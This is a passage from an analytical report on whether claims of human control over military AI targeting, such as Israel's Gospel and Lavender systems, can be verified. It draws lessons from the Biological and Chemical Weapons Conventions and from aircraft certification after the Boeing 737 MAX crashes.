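Later reporting has added detail without settling the matter. A Washington Post investigation in December 2024, reprinted in the NZ Herald, found that the army used Gospel, which marks buildings, to refill its target list quickly enough to keep bombing. According to The Jerusalem Post, the investigation also found that senior officers had debated whether the systems' recommendations received enough scrutiny. Kahn and colleagues cite the same investigation for their view that the early reports of approvals within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. But the second point doesn't contradict the early reports, since a commander could accept a low confidence level and analysts could still approve names in seconds.

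In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's acronym for collateral damage, presented testimony from 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Abraham co-directed the film, so it is not fully independent of the 2024 report, and the two may share some witnesses. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* points out that Israeli officials condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it. Zlochin (2026) criticizes it more specifically in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubting that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe.

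The Israeli army said that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war in Gaza, or about 430 a day. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that at that rate, knowing that a human signs off on each strike tells us very little about who is dying or on what scale. An auditor would therefore need figures for the whole campaign as well as records of individual strikes.

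RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems. Much less access might settle the question of approval times. Without naming any targets, a cleared inspector could publish the median time per target, the share that analysts rejected and how often they opened the underlying intelligence. Those figures would support the IDF's account if it is right.

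### What the supplier can see

An AI company's ability to check a claim of human control depends on where its model runs. The table applies to contracts that give the company no special access.

| What a supplier might check | Its own cloud | The army's classified network | A weapon without a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version in use** | Yes | Only if the army reports it | Only the version it delivered |
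| **Requests and answers** | Usually | No | No |
| **Whether a person checked before a strike** | Rarely, since approval happens elsewhere | No | No |
| **Who was hit** | No | No | No |
| **Whether it can halt use** | Yes, technically | No | No |

Anthropic's position at the Pentagon matched the middle column, while OpenAI's cloud-only agreement puts it in the first column. OpenAI's statement that it can "independently verify" compliance with its limits is therefore reasonable for use of the model itself, but not for what an officer does with the model's answer in another system.

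A claim of human control is hardest to verify for a weapon without a connection. For example, the supplier of such a drone could examine its log only if the log survived the attack and the army chose to share it.

Giving the supplier more access can also reduce the army's control, which is why Wei and Shu want the state to control versions and logs. Attestation could reduce this conflict, because a classified network could send the supplier signed proof of which version is in use without revealing any prompts.

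### Is partial verification enough?

Those who think verification is hopeless have two good arguments. The first is that software can change without visible signs, as BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* stresses. The second is that states fear what inspectors will learn. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not enough to endanger the state being monitored. *The Manhattan Trap* infers that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

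Gubrud and Altmann accept that software is hard to inspect but think partial verification can still deter cheating. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they argue that sealed records, routine inspections and national intelligence would together make violations too risky given their uncertain military benefit. They add that effective autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which a state would struggle to hide. This last argument was more persuasive in 2013 than it is now, because Ukraine has small modules that let a drone finish an attack alone. It still applies to large swarms and other systems that need field trials.

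*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as giving one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Inspectors can therefore succeed without being certain. If they challenged a random 5 percent of attacks and could recognise an unapproved one from its record, an army that made 100 unapproved attacks would have a 99 percent chance of exposure, and one that made ten would have a 40 percent chance. Inspectors would probably catch a policy of autonomous attacks but could easily miss a few isolated ones.

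Outsiders can partly verify a claim of human control over past attacks if the state registers its weapons and opens its records. Such verification does much less to prevent a sudden change, because an army could comply throughout peacetime and install autonomous software on the first day of a war. No method discussed here can reliably rule that out, so a treaty should not include a guarantee against it.

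For decision-support software, the disputed claim is that people properly judge the targets it proposes. Uncertainty about hidden autonomous modes hardly matters here, since the army admits that the software proposes targets. An army can support its claim with approval times and trials with planted errors, and a cleared inspector can check both without reading source code.

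## What have binding regimes in other fields achieved?

No binding regime yet requires armed forces to open their AI systems to outsiders, so nobody can observe how well one would work. Three older, legally binding regimes offer indirect evidence, and they differ in who checks compliance.

| Regime | Main rule | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | States may not develop, make or stockpile biological weapons | No inspectorate |
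| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | States may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and must destroy those they have | International inspectors |
| **Aircraft certification** | A manufacturer must show that a new design meets published safety rules | A national regulator, which leaves much of the work to the manufacturer |

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto.

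The Soviet Union had one of those vetoes. It ratified the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident involving biological weapons but had no right to inspect the laboratory. Western governments learned the scale of the programme largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

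The treaty's legal force alone therefore failed to stop a major party's offensive programme for 17 years. The United States, by contrast, had given up its own offensive programme by presidential decision in 1969, before the treaty existed.

In 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that, according to *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, would add a system of declarations, on-site visits and challenge investigations. On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, report the main objections as being that inspections could expose companies' trade secrets and American biodefence work, and that they had "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" in guilty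 countries because those countries could hide their weapons work at sites they had no duty to declare.

According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, other governments thought the draft was flawed but struck a reasonable balance between intrusion and secrecy. NTI adds that the chairman saw no point in continuing without the United States, which has one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. The final session ended in failure in the early hours of 18 August (Rissanen 2001, *A Turning Point to Nowhere*).

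All of Mahley's objections apply to military AI. A drone maker has trade secrets, an army has good reason to hide its weapons' weaknesses, and a state could keep forbidden software on an undeclared computer. But without inspectors, even imperfect ones, other states must wait for a defector to reveal violations.

Military AI is harder to inspect than biological weapons in one respect. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons outright, so an inspector who finds one has found a violation. Most proposed rules for military AI would permit most systems and regulate their accuracy and use, which an inspector can't judge just by finding a system. Military AI is easier to check in another respect, because armies use it openly and often, and each strike leaves something to investigate.

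### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and had 193 parties in December 2025, according to SIPRI. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They rely on three procedures:

- **Declarations:** each state lists its chemical weapons, the factories that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain dangerous chemicals.
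- **Routine inspections:** inspectors visit declared sites to check that the lists are accurate. The American Chemical Society (ACS) describes these visits as cooperative.
- **Challenge inspections:** any party can demand an inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state cannot refuse a challenge inspection and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to the convention, but it must give inspectors enough access to resolve the suspicion.

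The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) reports that states have destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they declared. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. States also declared 97 production facilities, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful work. By August 2025, inspectors had made 3,518 weapons inspections and 4,891 industry inspections. Chemical companies have trade secrets to protect, so the industry inspections suggest that secrecy need not rule out inspection.

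Challenge inspections have a much poorer record, because no state has ever requested one. In its first five years as a party, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but never asked for an inspection. A government that makes such a request may have to reveal its intelligence, may face a request in return, and will look foolish if the team finds nothing. States have preferred to ask for improvised missions in places such as Syria, Iraq and Ukraine, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW's staff have no authority to act on their own initiative, as the organisation's head told states after allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026)).

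### What Syria kept

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American airstrikes, after a sarin attack in Ghouta killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, and in January 2016 the OPCW verified that the entire declared stockpile had been destroyed.

President Bashar al-Assad's government had not declared everything. It amended its declaration 20 times, and inspectors could never confirm that it was complete. The government also continued its chemical attacks. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force used sarin twice in Lataminah in March 2017, and that a Syrian helicopter dropped chlorine on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. The United States and its allies responded to the Douma attack with airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical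 Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

In 2021 the other parties suspended Syria's rights under the convention. They restored its vote in July 2026; by then Assad had fallen and a new government was cooperating (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). The new government had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). In May inspectors found a hidden cache that included 42 aerial bombs, and in August they verified that the bombs had been destroyed (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). More than 100 further sites may have belonged to the programme, compared with the 26 previously known (Sampson, *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile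 security transition*, 2026).

Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In January 2026 inspectors travelled to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that they had asked the authorities to safeguard. The cylinders had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that the country will ever have a completely accurate declaration, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026).

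The Chemical Weapons Convention banned all of Syria's chemical weapons, declared or not, but inspectors could count only the declared ones. The declared weapons are gone, while Assad's government kept others for years. This suggests that inspection, and not only the ban, accounted for much of the disarmament. The comparison probably overstates the effect of inspection, though, because governments tend to declare the weapons they are prepared to give up.

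Three lessons carry over to military AI:

- **A register needs an independent check.** If an army registers 500 armed drones, inspectors can examine those 500, but they need intelligence, wreckage or witnesses to find the others.
- **Secrecy can have limits.** A state could hide a drone's radio codes from inspectors and still have to show them the record of a disputed strike.
- **Inspections should not depend on accusations.** If inspectors could open a sealed strike record only when one government accused another, they might never open any, which is another reason for random sampling.

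Requiring destruction would work much less well for AI models than it has for chemical weapons. States took until 2023 to destroy their declared chemical weapons, and none of them could rebuild its stockpile quickly. A model with 13 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 26 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. An inspector who watches an army delete the model can't tell whether another copy exists.

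Software also leaves less evidence behind than chemical weapons do. In August 2025, eight months after Assad fell, a sample from an undeclared Syrian site tested positive for a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. A drone that ran a forbidden targeting mode last year has no such residue, so inspectors depend on the army having logged it at the time.

### An aircraft that met the rules

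Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft in the United States, the manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets the agency's safety rules. The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees, called *authorised representatives*, make many of the checks on its behalf.

Flying has become much safer under binding certification. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated that the worldwide risk of death fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Certification contributed to this decline, but so did better engines, pilot training and air traffic control.

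The second period includes the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that relied on one sensor at a time, and it repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

An 18-month inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020)). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but it describes in detail how the FAA delegated oversight to Boeing employees. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, activated in error. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more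 than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic, and Boeing did not tell the FAA. In 2016, a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation within the company but didn't tell the regulator, according to Business Jet Traveler.

The Transportation Department's inspector general identified another failure. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the tail and extended its use to low speeds. FAA flight test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not.

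The aircraft had nevertheless passed. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said, according to Good Morning America. A testable rule gives false assurance if its test assumes the wrong thing about how people behave. An army would make the same mistake if it assumed operators would be as careful in combat as they were in the trial.

Before letting the 737 MAX fly again, the FAA required MCAS to use two sensors, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). In December 2020 Congress changed the law on delegation:

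- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including changes to systems that can act without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf.
- The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on critical features.
- Companies face penalties if supervisors interfere with those employees' work for the regulator.

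The FAA also took back Boeing's authority to issue final certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and returned part of it only in September 2025. Even after the reforms, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 because workers had not refitted four bolts. But that was a production fault, so it provides little evidence about whether design certification has improved.

All four legal changes could apply to military AI. Suppose an engineer at the vehicle-marking supplier discovers that version 2.0 marks 8 percent of civilian vehicles. Such a law would require the supplier to tell the army's testers, and managers who pressed the engineer to keep quiet would risk a penalty. A supplier's internal review carries neither that requirement nor that penalty.

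The rest of the aviation system is harder to copy for military AI. Airliner crashes become public, and investigators usually recover the flight recorders. After a mistaken strike, the witnesses may live in enemy territory and the army may hold the only records. Aviation also has more than one regulator able to act. China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX before the United States, the manufacturer's home regulator, did. A defence ministry, by contrast, is usually buyer, user and regulator at once. Britain partly separated those roles for military aircraft by creating the Military Aviation Authority after the Nimrod inquiry, but the authority is still part of the ministry. Unlike airliners, military AI systems must also work while an enemy tries to confuse them.

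### How far can three cases go?

These three cases are prominent rather than randomly chosen, and they differ in much more than inspection. The Soviet programme grew during the Cold War, while states destroyed most chemical weapons after it ended. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, twelve years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, so the treaty does not account for all of that destruction.

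States may also accept inspectors mainly for weapons they no longer value. Chemical weapons work poorly against troops with masks and protective suits. Armed forces are buying AI because they expect it to help them win, so they may resist the kind of inspections they accepted for nerve gas.

Counting violations is also misleading, because regimes with inspectors find more of them. The OPCW documented 20 likely or confirmed chemical attacks in Syria, some of them by Islamic State. The Biological Weapons Convention might have fewer proven breaches simply because nobody has the job of looking for them.

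All three regimes are binding, so they also can't show how outside checking would work without legal force. The current use of outside evaluators inside AI laboratories is closer to that arrangement, but it began only a few months ago and doesn't appear to cover military use.

The Soviet programme shows that signing a ban doesn't guarantee that a state will obey it, and Syria shows that inspections don't guarantee compliance either. Neither case shows how much inspections would reduce mistaken strikes. Two allies could start to find out by inspecting a random sample of each other's strike records for a year and publishing what each army changed as a result.
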